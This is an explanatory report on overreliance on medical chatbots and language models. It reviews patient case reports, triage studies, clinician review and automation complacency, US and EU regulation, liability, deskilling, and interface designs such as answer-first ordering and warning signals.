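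The man had bromide poisoning, but it is unclear what part ChatGPT played in it. *After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide* notes that the doctors never obtained his chat logs and could only guess that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. He may have asked what can replace chloride without saying he meant in food, and bromide could have been a reasonable answer to that chemistry question. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) criticises headlines about dangerous ChatGPT advice for sensationalising a less dramatic report.

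The evidence is better in a case from Switzerland, where doctors had an excerpt from the patient's conversation with ChatGPT. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a 63-year-old man who began to see double a few days after a catheter procedure for an irregular heartbeat. The specialist who had performed the procedure called the symptom a harmless after-effect, but told him to see a general practitioner or go to the emergency department if it came back. When it did, he asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) whether visual disturbance was possible after the procedure.

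ChatGPT confirmed that it was, listed several minor causes and wrote that most such disturbances pass on their own. It also advised him to inform his doctor. He stayed at home for about 24 hours, then called an ambulance after a third episode. He had suffered a transient ischaemic attack, a temporary blockage of blood flow to the brain that can precede a stroke. Scans showed no lasting damage, and he went home after two days without symptoms.

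This is a clear example of overreliance, because the man already suspected a stroke and had instructions to seek care, yet relied on a chatbot's answer instead. But the title's "caused by ChatGPT" goes too far, since nobody can know whether he would have gone to hospital sooner without it. A doctor had reassured him before he asked ChatGPT, and he told the hospital that he had hoped for a milder explanation that would save him the trip. He had also shaped the answer with his question, like the simulated patients who pushed a preferred diagnosis. When Saenger and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether the same symptom could be a stroke, the answer was not to delay seeking care.

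In a third case, a chatbot both helped and harmed a patient. *LLM-supported self-diagnosis and self-treatment of familial Mediterranean fever* (Pauz, Kremer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 34-year-old man who had had attacks of fever and severe abdominal pain since childhood. Almost three decades of tests had not explained them. In June 2025 he described the attacks to DeepSeek's R1 model, adding details over several turns. Once he mentioned that each attack ended after about four days, the model put familial Mediterranean fever, an inherited inflammatory disease, at the top of its list.

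The model repeatedly recommended seeing a specialist, but it also suggested doses of colchicine, the usual treatment. The man arranged his own genetic test, bought the drug in Egypt and started taking it unsupervised. His attacks stopped, but his liver enzymes rose, and he had to pause the drug and restart at half the dose. Specialists later confirmed the diagnosis, so he had been right to believe it. His mistake was to act on the dosing suggestions and ignore the advice to see a specialist first.

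These cases cannot show how often following a chatbot's advice harms patients. Doctors write up unusual patients, and they never learn about most people who followed the advice unharmed, or who were harmed but did not mention the chatbot. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure of about 40 million people a day using ChatGPT for health questions. If one in a million of them were seriously harmed, there would be 40 cases a day, yet doctors might publish only a handful a year. Studies of chatbots' answers do not measure the rate of harm either. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes an experiment in which both experts and lay people judged only 31% of ChatGPT's answers to incomplete questions correct, but the experiment did not measure how many people would have delayed treatment as a result.

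### Emergencies and the form of the answer

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 vignettes, each in 16 variants. For each variant, the chatbot had to choose one of four levels of care: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. It chose too low a level in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%) to clear emergencies. When patients could have stayed at home, 64.8% of its responses recommended more care than they needed, mostly a routine appointment.

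The 51.6% comes from only four vignettes about two conditions. Twenty-eight of the 33 errors concerned an asthma attack, and the other five concerned diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In one version of the asthma case, ChatGPT Health pointed out an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough and then explained it away. In a separate test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, none of its 128 responses undertriaged the patient. Pooling the two sets would give 33 errors in 192 responses, or about 17%, so the rate depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers include.

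The tool's crisis banner, which links to an American suicide helpline, was also unreliable. It appeared in all 16 responses to a man who had thought about taking pills, but in none of the 16 when the same account included normal laboratory results.

Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that making the tool choose a single level may have hidden the more hedged advice it would give in an open conversation. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. In their first experiment, which used their own asthma case, GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models each recommended emergency care in all 25 runs when they answered in prose, but in only 0 to 6 of 25 when they had to pick a letter. An early version of the paper concluded that natural conversation rescues triage.

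The researchers withdrew that general claim after repeating the test on the original 60 vignettes. They gave six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the vignettes in their original wording and with the same facts in a patient's words.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy on all 60 cases | Emergencies undertriaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
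| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's | Prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |

This time, models that answered in prose appeared to miss more emergencies. But two other language models converted each prose answer into one of the four levels, which have no step between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "now". They assigned the 24-to-48-hour level to all the prose answers that counted as undertriage, although those answers typically told the patient to get care the same day. For ketoacidosis without test results, the usual advice was to check blood sugar and ketones at once, see a doctor that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not measure them. A doctor who reviewed a sample of 23 answers rated 20 as safe, and did not agree with the original study that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department immediately.

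In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of three small open models to find the source of the effect. Signals in that activity separated emergencies from other cases almost perfectly while the models processed the case, whether or not they would have to answer with a letter. The signals were weaker at the point where the model chose its letter. This suggests that a model can internally distinguish an emergency and still give the wrong letter. The letter format lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 4B by about 17 points but raised that of the larger Gemma 3 12B by 10, so it cannot explain triage failures in general.

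The 51.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, but the doctor's favourable ratings do not show whether its prose answers are safe for patients. In the larger experiment, about 60% of the models' prose answers made the advice to seek urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or report. A doctor can easily follow such a plan, but a frightened person with no ketone meter may remember only the part about checking. Bean and colleagues' participants often missed the correct part of an answer that was only partly right. *CARE-Bench* makes the similar point that ambiguous advice can lead lay users towards too little care or too much. To test whether the answers are safe, researchers would have to let patients reply and record what they decide.

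In a newer test, from July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues put 150 questions about breathing and lung disease to three chatbots (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*). The chatbots answered in prose instead of letters, and respiratory physicians graded the answers. Fifty of the questions described patients who needed emergency care immediately. ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency of 8% of these, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. The 8% is only four errors, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%. A third of the questions were emergencies by design, so such errors would be much rarer among the questions people ordinarily ask. However, the researchers excluded questions too incomplete to judge, the kind that caused trouble in Bean and colleagues' trial.

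### When a doctor is hard to reach

*Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (GMJ News, 2026) summarises a commentary in Annals of Internal Medicine, which argues that patients' growing reliance on chatbots reflects failures in access to care more than enthusiasm for technology. According to the commentary, it makes little sense to compare a chatbot with a doctor if the patient cannot see one, and the fair comparison may be with no advice at all.

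Polls suggest that a substantial minority of people who use AI for health information do so partly because they have trouble getting care. In KFF's March 2026 poll, 19% of these users gave the cost of seeing a professional as a major reason, and 18% said they had no regular doctor or could not get an appointment. Among users under 30, the shares were 29% and 38%. In a late 2025 survey by West Health and Gallup, 14% of recent users said they had been unable to pay for a visit, and 16% said they could not reach a provider. PBS reports that about four in ten wanted help outside normal business hours. But 71% in the same survey wanted quick answers, and 59% liked to do their own research before seeing a doctor. Without a chatbot, many of these people would use a search engine and then see a doctor.

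Whether a chatbot does good overall depends on how many of the people who ask it would otherwise have gone to hospital and how many would have stayed at home. Suppose 100 people have an emergency, and without a chatbot 60 would go to hospital and 40 would stay at home. If a chatbot correctly sent 92% of each group to hospital and everyone followed its advice, 92 would go, which is 32 more than before. However, about five of the original 60 would now stay at home on its advice. The Swiss patient, who had a hospital nearby and instructions to use it, resembles those five.

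The example assumes that people describe their symptoms fully and follow the chatbot's advice, which participants in Bean and colleagues' study often failed to do. The study's control group also provides the closest thing to a test of the access argument, because its members had no doctor either. The chatbots did not help people choose the right level of care any better than Google did. Newer models that ask more questions might, but a new trial would have to compare them with Google.

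Some evidence suggests that chatbots help patients who do see a doctor. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes an experiment that Google offered to 5,960 American adults through its health app. Participants whose chatbot followed set steps for preparing a visit more often felt ready for the appointment and confident about what to ask than those whose chatbot had minimal instructions. Clinicians rated conversations with the two chatbots as similarly safe. The study does not show whether the appointments went better, because participants answered a survey right after the conversation. It also had no group that prepared without a chatbot.

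## Why organisations count on human review

Hospitals that adopt a language model usually have a clinician check its answers, a safeguard that patients who ask a chatbot at home don't have. AHRQ calls this clinician "the final filter". The check lets a hospital use a model it knows to be imperfect. But the number of errors the clinician catches depends on working conditions, and careful checking takes time, which hospitals often buy these tools to save.

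### What persuades a hospital to adopt a model

Test scores are the easiest evidence to find. Takahashi (2025), in *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?*, describes widely publicised reports that models score close to 100% on medical knowledge tests, and argues that these reports have strongly influenced how people compare models with doctors. Scores on other tests can be much lower. Digital Medicine Society's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026), a briefing for a meeting hosted by the American Medical Association, gives ranges of 84% to 90% on tests of medical knowledge, 45% to 69% on clinical decisions and 40% to 50% on patient safety. The strongest current models score higher, but buyers still need to check what each score measures.

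Results from real clinics can mislead buyers too. The same briefing cites the reductions in errors at Penda Health's Kenyan clinics as an example of measurable impact, but the reductions became clear only after Penda had coached its staff. A hospital that buys similar software without the coaching has little reason to expect the same reductions.

Gitau (2026) writes in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* that AI for classifying bone-marrow cells is being developed mainly to make up for scarce specialists and save pathologists' time. A hospital with too few pathologists to read its slides also has too few to check a program's readings carefully.

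According to the Digital Medicine Society, hospitals pay for installation, training and monitoring, while insurers or other providers may get much of the benefit. Hospitals can recover some of their costs by having each clinician see more patients, which leaves less time to review each output.

The clinician who reviews a language model's answers may have had no say in buying it. Takahashi notes that most American physicians are now employees, and that AI developers and the companies that sell electronic records are driving the spread of language models in medicine. Calling the product "support" for a doctor's decision suits the vendor and reassures the hospital that a qualified person will make the final decision.

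### How many physicians use AI

The American Medical Association's press release *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81% of American physicians use AI in their practices. The survey behind it, the association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), describes the same 81% as "awareness or use". In January and February 2026, 72% of respondents said they used AI for at least one task in their practice, and another 9% were unsure which tools their practice offered. The 72% was up from 48% in 2024, but the association had since lengthened its list of tasks and begun to count partly completed questionnaires.

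Far fewer physicians in the survey, 17%, used AI to assist with diagnosis, though this was up from 12% in 2024. That category could include both language models and programs that read images. But 39% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, and these summaries can also influence a diagnosis.

Most of these physicians have had little preparation for reviewing AI output. Some 27% had no AI training from any source, and only 11% of the rest said they had received a lot. The Digital Medicine Society says many clinicians turn to consumer chatbots when their employer offers nothing suitable. The employer then has not validated the model and may not know that anyone is using it.

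### Two errors a day

Suppose a hospital's model produces 200 outputs a day, 2% of them are wrong, and the clinician who reviews them catches half of the four errors. The hospital can truthfully report that a clinician reviewed every output, even though two errors get through each day, or about 500 in a year of 250 working days.

She would need more time to catch more errors. If a proper check takes three minutes, 200 checks take ten hours, which is longer than most shifts. At 30 seconds each, they take an hour and 40 minutes, but half a minute is barely enough to read a paragraph, let alone look for a test result that the model left out.

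The reviewer can also add errors. If she wrongly changes 1% of the 196 correct outputs, she creates about two new errors a day, as many as she removes. This possibility is central to the argument for removing the reviewer once a model is good enough.

A better model makes fewer errors, but it may also make the reviewer less vigilant, an effect that AHRQ calls automation complacency. Suppose a new model is wrong in 0.5% of outputs, or one a day, and the clinician now catches a fifth of its errors. On average, 0.8 errors a day get through, so patients are safer than before. But her review still takes as long as it did, and it now removes one error every five days, down from two a day.

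These catch rates are invented, and the true rate will vary with the task. Clinicians have more expertise than the students in Skitka's flight simulator, but the students had a correct gauge in front of them, and clinicians often have no equivalent.

AHRQ points out that hospitals often introduce AI to lighten clinicians' mental workload, and that clinicians may review its output less carefully to get that benefit. They may also check an output less closely when it confirms what they already suspect. A clinician who lets software write her notes may remember less about the patient, because people remember information better when they have produced it themselves. She then has less to compare with the model's next suggestion.

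Review becomes harder when a model carries out several steps in a row. The Digital Medicine Society describes systems that propose a diagnosis, then tests, then a plan, where an early mistake can lead to a coherent but wrong result. If a model wrongly diagnoses a kidney stone, for example, painkillers, fluids and a routine scan all follow sensibly. A reviewer who checks only whether the plan fits the diagnosis will approve it and miss the error.

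The society concludes that "human in the loop" describes a position in a workflow and does not guarantee meaningful oversight. Reviewers also need time, information and the authority to overrule the system, but in many hospitals they do not consistently have these.

### What an approval leaves out

When a clinician approves a model's output, the record usually contains only the final note. Unless the software also stored her opinion from before she saw the output, nobody can tell later whether she had reached the same diagnosis herself or accepted the model's. The hospital then cannot calculate her RAIR or RSR and may not notice that she has stopped checking.

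A hospital can learn little about how well its clinicians review outputs by counting how often they reject them. If four of a day's 200 outputs are wrong, a perfect reviewer would accept 98% of the outputs. A reviewer who rejected four at random each day would also accept 98%, but would catch an error only about once every 12 or 13 days. The hospital could tell the two apart only if it knew which outputs were wrong.

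Recording a first opinion for every case would take up some of the time the tool was meant to save. A hospital could instead record one for a sample of cases, as in the paired-error audit that Amoei and colleagues propose.

### The American rule

American law rewards software makers for leaving the decision to a clinician. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software does not count as a medical device if it meets four criteria, and its maker then doesn't need clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The software must:

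1. not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing;
2. work with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines;
3. support or make recommendations to a health professional;
4. enable that professional to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance finalised on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The guidance is not binding, but developers can use it to see which products the agency does not intend to regulate.

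FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, partly because automation bias increases when a decision is urgent. A program built to rank diagnoses for emergency patients, such as the man with flank pain, would therefore probably remain a regulated device.

However, the boundary is unclear. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) criticises FDA for not defining "time-critical", though the agency's examples help somewhat. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event can avoid oversight, but one that predicts an event within the next 24 hours cannot.

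Outside emergencies, the agency allows more than it used to. It does not intend to regulate a program that lists possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, or that gives a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable, if the output is meant "to be reviewed, revised, and finalized by the HCP" (health care professional). Previously, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, unregulated software could offer only a list. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists agreed with more wrong diagnoses when GPT-4 gave them a list of five than when it gave them one, so the old rule was not obviously safer. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes the guidance as part of a shift that lets more products reach the market without FDA review.

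To meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what data the software needs and how they built and tested it. The output should also flag missing or unexpected patient information. If a program matches patients to a published guideline, a doctor can compare the two line by line. A language model has no such list of rules to display, and any explanation it writes may be a justification added afterwards, like the ones GPT-4V wrote for a skin classifier's verdicts. FDA also wants clinicians to be able to understand how the software's logic applied to the particular patient, which a developer may struggle to show for a language model. Covington lists AI among the subjects the guidance doesn't address, although the agency mentions it in passing as one method that developers may need to describe.

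The fourth criterion concerns what the software is intended to make possible. It does not require evidence that clinicians catch the software's mistakes, and the agency says only that some developers may need to test usability. The agency's passage on automation bias cites one paper, from 2004, about time-critical decision systems. A developer could satisfy the recommendations with pages of clear documentation, even if a doctor with 200 outputs to approve never opened them.

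The criteria also depend on the developer's intended use for the product, so they do not directly govern a doctor who types a patient's findings into a general chatbot. The exemption covers only software intended for health professionals, so FDA treats software that gives medical recommendations to patients as a device. For some products, however, it chooses not to enforce the rules.

### The European rule

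The EU's AI Act addresses overreliance by name in its rule on human oversight of high-risk systems (European Commission, *Article 14*). Providers must supply such a system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output, especially when the system advises people on decisions.

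Awareness alone may do little to prevent errors. In Skitka's study, explanations did not reduce participants' errors of omission. In Qazi and colleagues' study, planted errors lowered physicians' scores despite their training. Article 14 sets no minimum for the share of errors a reviewer must catch or the time a review must take.

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply to any system. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems and took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

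| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| AI in products under EU safety law, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Stand-alone systems for the uses listed in the Act | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |

The 2028 date will apply to most diagnostic software. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that an AI medical device counts as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, which is the case for most decision-support software. A general chatbot whose maker does not intend it for medical use may fall outside this category, even if doctors use it for diagnosis.

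Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. A hospital that installs a tool in early 2028 could therefore use it for years without Article 14 applying, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment also affects reviewers directly, because organisations that use AI no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about it, only to take measures to support that knowledge.

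Article 14 may never apply to medical devices in its present form. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of device law, and the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) explains that under this proposal AI medical devices would no longer have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements. The Commission could still impose particular requirements later. The European Parliament proposed a similar change during the negotiations over the July amendment, but Taylor Wessing reports that the final compromise left it out. The Parliament aims to vote on its position on the December proposal in early 2027, according to a progress report by the Council of the European Union.

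### Who is liable

The physician remains responsible for a decision whether she follows the model or overrules it, according to the Digital Medicine Society. In an American malpractice case, the main questions are usually whether she gave the care a reasonable physician would have given and, if not, whether that failure harmed the patient.

If the emergency doctor accepted the model's diagnosis of a kidney stone and the man died of a ruptured aneurysm, a court would ask whether a reasonable doctor would have done the ultrasound. The model's advice would not by itself excuse her. If the model had ranked the aneurysm first and she had dismissed it, his family could point to the model's written warning. Takahashi cites work suggesting that juries may penalise a physician after a bad outcome whether she accepted the AI's recommendation or overruled it.

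Takahashi concludes that the most prudent use of medical AI may be to confirm a decision the physician has already made. That may be good legal advice, but following it loses much of the medical benefit. A doctor who uses the model only to confirm her diagnosis gains nothing when she is wrong and the model is right, unless she is willing to change her mind. If she includes her diagnosis in the question, content steering also makes the confirmation less reliable.

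Patients can also sue a hospital for an employee's negligence or for choosing or supervising software carelessly, and they may have a claim against the developer if the product was defective. How courts would divide the blame is uncertain. Gitau notes that the AI Act requires monitoring and traceability but does not settle how the clinician, the hospital and the developer should share responsibility. Until courts or legislators settle this, a hospital or developer that requires a clinician's approval can at least argue that the clinician had the final say. When the American Medical Association asked physicians which of seven regulatory measures would most increase their trust in AI, clear liability rules ranked highest on average, and 31% put them first.

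Legal responsibility does not guarantee that anybody checks a language model's answers. In the American case Mata v. Avianca, the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a brief, and it invented several court decisions. Another lawyer, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief without checking them, although he was personally accountable for the filing and a few minutes in a legal database would have exposed the problem. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, and in 2023 a judge fined both men and their firm $5,000. In court, the opposing side has a strong reason to look for mistakes, but nobody has a similar interest in proving a diagnosis wrong while the patient is still being treated. The case cannot show how often lawyers miss invented citations, since the ones they catch never reach a judge.

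### Loss of skill after using AI

A reviewer needs to know enough to recognise a wrong diagnosis, and routine use of AI could weaken that knowledge. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced a program in late 2021 to spot growths on the live video. Doctors then used the program in some examinations but not others, depending on the date.

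The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the program arrived with 648 from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

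The study had no comparison group of centres that never used the program, so something else may have changed at the same time. Workload is one possibility, because busier doctors may miss more, and the total number of examinations, including the 734 with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Doctors using the program found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is lower than their unaided rate of 28.4% before it arrived. If they had only become worse at working alone, one would expect the aided rate to be at least as high as the old unaided one. The difference could be due to chance, but it would also fit a heavier workload or a later group of patients with fewer adenomas.

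Even if the program caused the decline, the doctors may have kept their ability and searched less carefully on days without it because they had grown used to its help. The difference matters to a hospital because a reminder might restore effort, whereas doctors would need practice to recover lost ability. Three months of data also cannot show whether the decline would continue or reverse.

The numbers do not apply to language models. Finding a growth on moving video is a perceptual task, the kind in which the Digital Medicine Society considers unaided performance most at risk. A doctor making a diagnosis from a patient's history has to recall diseases and weigh evidence. Lost practice may still have an effect, since a doctor who always reads the model's differential first seldom has to produce her own. Researchers could test this by giving doctors vignettes to solve without help before and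 after several months of using a language model, and comparing them with similar doctors who did not use one.

In the American Medical Association's survey, 70% of physicians were clearly worried about loss of skill among current students and residents, while 28% were as worried about losing their own. The Polish study provides no evidence about trainees, because every doctor in it had learned to work without AI. A resident who has used a language model since medical school may never have developed the skill that a reviewer needs.

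## Ways to make reliance match accuracy

A useful remedy has to help people reject a model's wrong answers while still accepting its right ones. A hospital could end most overreliance by persuading its doctors to ignore the model, but the doctors would then lose its help in cases where only the model is right. Many experiments report only an average score, which can rise even if people get worse at rejecting wrong answers or at accepting right ones.

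### A model that compares its answer with the doctor's

In the first trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with GPT-4 scored barely higher than doctors without it, perhaps because many did not know how to question it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to address this with a custom version of GPT-4. After the doctor pasted in the whole case, the model followed built-in instructions to analyse it independently, show where its answer and the doctor's agreed and differed, and comment on each diagnosis. The doctor could then ask further questions.

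Seventy American physicians, 39 of them residents, had an hour to work through up to six vignettes from Goh's trial. The researchers randomly assigned 27 physicians to see the model's analysis before answering. The other 43 answered first, using references such as PubMed or Google, then saw the analysis and could revise. Scores averaged 85% when physicians saw the analysis first and 82% when they saw it second, compared with 75% for conventional resources. The model alone averaged 87%.

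The 75% is the score of the answers that the AI-second group gave before seeing the model's analysis, not the score of a separate control group. That group's gain of 6.8 points (95% CI 4.0 to 9.6) therefore includes whatever the doctors would have gained from a second look at the case without AI, and no group took such a second look. The AI-first result avoids this problem because it compares the first answers of two groups of doctors.

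Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for their trial's better results than Goh's, since the model alone scored about the same in both. But their participants also had more experience with generative AI, with 8% new to it compared with 32% in Goh's trial. Pasting in the full case may have helped as much as comparing answers did. No group used the same tool without the comparison, although the model left it out in about 10% of AI-second cases.

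The trial mainly tests whether doctors accept good advice, because GPT-4 did well on these vignettes and the researchers planted no errors. On clinically actionable decisions (final diagnoses and next steps), the AI-second group's answers still got worse in 12 cases, or 8%, while they improved in 52 and stayed the same in 83. In 11 of the 12, the doctor lost one point out of four. Some of these doctors may have followed bad advice, while others may have dropped a useful test after rethinking the case themselves.

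### Who should answer first

The overall scores of the two groups differed by 3 points, which could easily be due to chance (95% CI −1.7 to 7.6). On actionable decisions, however, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (95% CI 1.1 to 16), or about a third of a point per case. This result is less certain than it looks from the interval, because it was one of several secondary outcomes and the researchers analysed it case by case, even though each doctor contributed several cases.

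Xu and colleagues recommend the opposite order, because more physicians in their skin-disease study deferred to the AI when its written explanation came first. But the order made no detectable difference to the final accuracy of physicians or lay people.

Both results make sense if people who see the AI's answer first follow it more often, whether it is right or wrong. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) measured accuracy separately for right and wrong AI answers. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked each of 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, with help from an image program. On findings that experts seldom dispute, when the program was right, radiologists who saw its output from the start were right 96% of the time, compared with 94% for those who gave their own answer before seeing it. When the program was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%.

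If those figures are accurate, seeing the output first helps on balance when the program is right more than two-thirds of the time, because a wrong answer loses 4 points and a right one gains 2. The program was right on 94% of all findings. With only 19 participants, the true threshold could be quite different.

The same reasoning applies to the invented set of 100 vignettes, where the older model is right on 85 and the better one on 95. Suppose a doctor who sees the model's answer first accepts more of its advice, both correct and incorrect, than a doctor who answers first.

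| | Accepts good advice | Resists bad advice | Score with the older model | Score with the better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the model's answer first | 90% | 40% | 87 | 94 |
| Answers first | 70% | 80% | 87 | 90 |

With the older model, the doctor's score is the same whether she answers before or after seeing the model's answer, but the order changes which patients get the wrong diagnosis. The doctor who sees the model's answer first gives up six diagnoses she would have got right, while the one who answers first gives up two. With the better model, the doctor who sees its answer first does clearly better. The doctors in Everett and colleagues' study were closer to this second case, because most of the advice they saw was good.

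Fogliato and colleagues also found that the order mattered less for critical findings. When the program flagged a non-critical finding, radiologists reported it 76% of the time if they saw the flag first and 65% if they answered first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. The researchers suggest that radiologists put more effort into the critical ones. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the main results, so it needs repeating before a hospital relies on it.

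### Keeping the model's answer independent

When the doctor answers first, the model may no longer give an independent second opinion. In the cases that Everett and colleagues examined, the model listed all of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% of the time when it had not. The recommended next steps also overlapped completely more often when the model had seen the doctor's answer (52% compared with 24%). The sample was small, with 29 cases from each group and only two vignettes.

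The built-in instructions told the model to finish its own analysis before considering the doctor's. But the doctors pasted in the case and their answers together, so the model had both from the start. Prompts that describe the doctor as unsure can reduce this content steering, but the model still receives her opinion.

Software could keep the doctor's diagnosis from influencing the model by sending the model only the findings and storing its answer. The doctor would record her own diagnosis before the software showed her both. Answering first would still protect her from the model's influence, and its answer could still differ from hers. The AI-second group may have done worse on actionable decisions partly because the model repeated what the doctors had written. Only a trial that kept the two answers separate could show how much of that disadvantage would remain.

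Even then, the doctor's suspicion could influence the model's answer through the findings she chose to record. If she suspected a kidney stone, she might note the blood in the urine and leave out the patient's smoking. Storing both answers also gives the hospital the record it needs for the paired-error audit that Amoei and colleagues propose.

### Warning signals

A doctor who knows that a model is wrong in 5% of cases still has to work out which cases those are. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial of a warning signal meant to help with this. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six vignettes and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the vignettes contained planted errors. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and,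 for each piece of advice, a numerical rating and a coloured light.

The rating was three language models' average confidence in the advice. According to the trial's registered plan, the light was red if this average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green only if it reached 100%, and orange in between. The plan lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 as the raters, so one of the raters had also supplied the advice.

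Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with flawed advice, the gain on those cases was about 15 points. But the average does not show how the signals affected scores on the three cases with good advice, where a red or orange light could have made physicians doubt a correct answer. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the lights from that of the accuracy figure, because the same group saw both.

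Planted errors probably make such a signal look better than it would be in practice. If researchers alter GPT-5.1's advice to make it wrong, GPT-5.1 may well give the altered version a low rating. But when GPT-5.1 makes an error on its own, it has already failed to detect that error once. The other two models may miss it too, since language models' errors tend to resemble one another more than they resemble doctors' errors.

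A wrong signal can do harm by reassuring the doctor. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, citations worked as an informal signal, and physicians were much less likely to keep a correct answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. Suppose a doctor catches half of a model's errors without signals. With signals, she catches 90% of the errors that come with a warning but only 20% of the rest, because she checks answers less carefully when there is no warning. She then catches more errors overall only if more than about 43% of them come with a warning.

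If the signal flags 80% of the errors, she catches 38 of the 50, 13 more than without the signal. If it flags only 40%, she catches 24, one fewer than without it. With these invented rates, a signal has to flag at least 43% of the errors to help her catch more of them.

A warning signal also has to avoid too many false alarms. If it flags 10% of the 950 correct answers, the doctor sees 95 false warnings and 40 true ones. If one in ten false warnings led her to reject a correct answer, she would reject about ten, nearly as many as the 13 extra errors she caught. A hospital should therefore test a signal on errors the model has made naturally, and count both the wrong answers doctors accept and the correct ones they reject.

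### Forced reflection

Software can make people think before they accept any answer, rather than marking particular answers as doubtful. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs that do this with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time recommended an answer and explained it. In the three designs, participants had to click to see the recommendation, answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

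| Share who chose the right ingredient to replace | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals where the AI was right (calculated from the other rows) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forced reflection reduced the share of people who followed the AI's wrong choice from 64% to 48%, but people made to reflect still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. Their accuracy when the AI was right seems to have fallen by about 5 points, which explains why overall accuracy hardly changed. The three designs did not differ significantly, so having to answer first had no clear advantage over a 30-second wait.

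People found these designs more complex than the ones that showed the recommendation immediately. Across the experiment, people who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when its AI was wrong, so a hospital that chose the design its staff liked most could pick a less safe one. Buçinca and colleagues also found signs that forced reflection helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can worsen performance.

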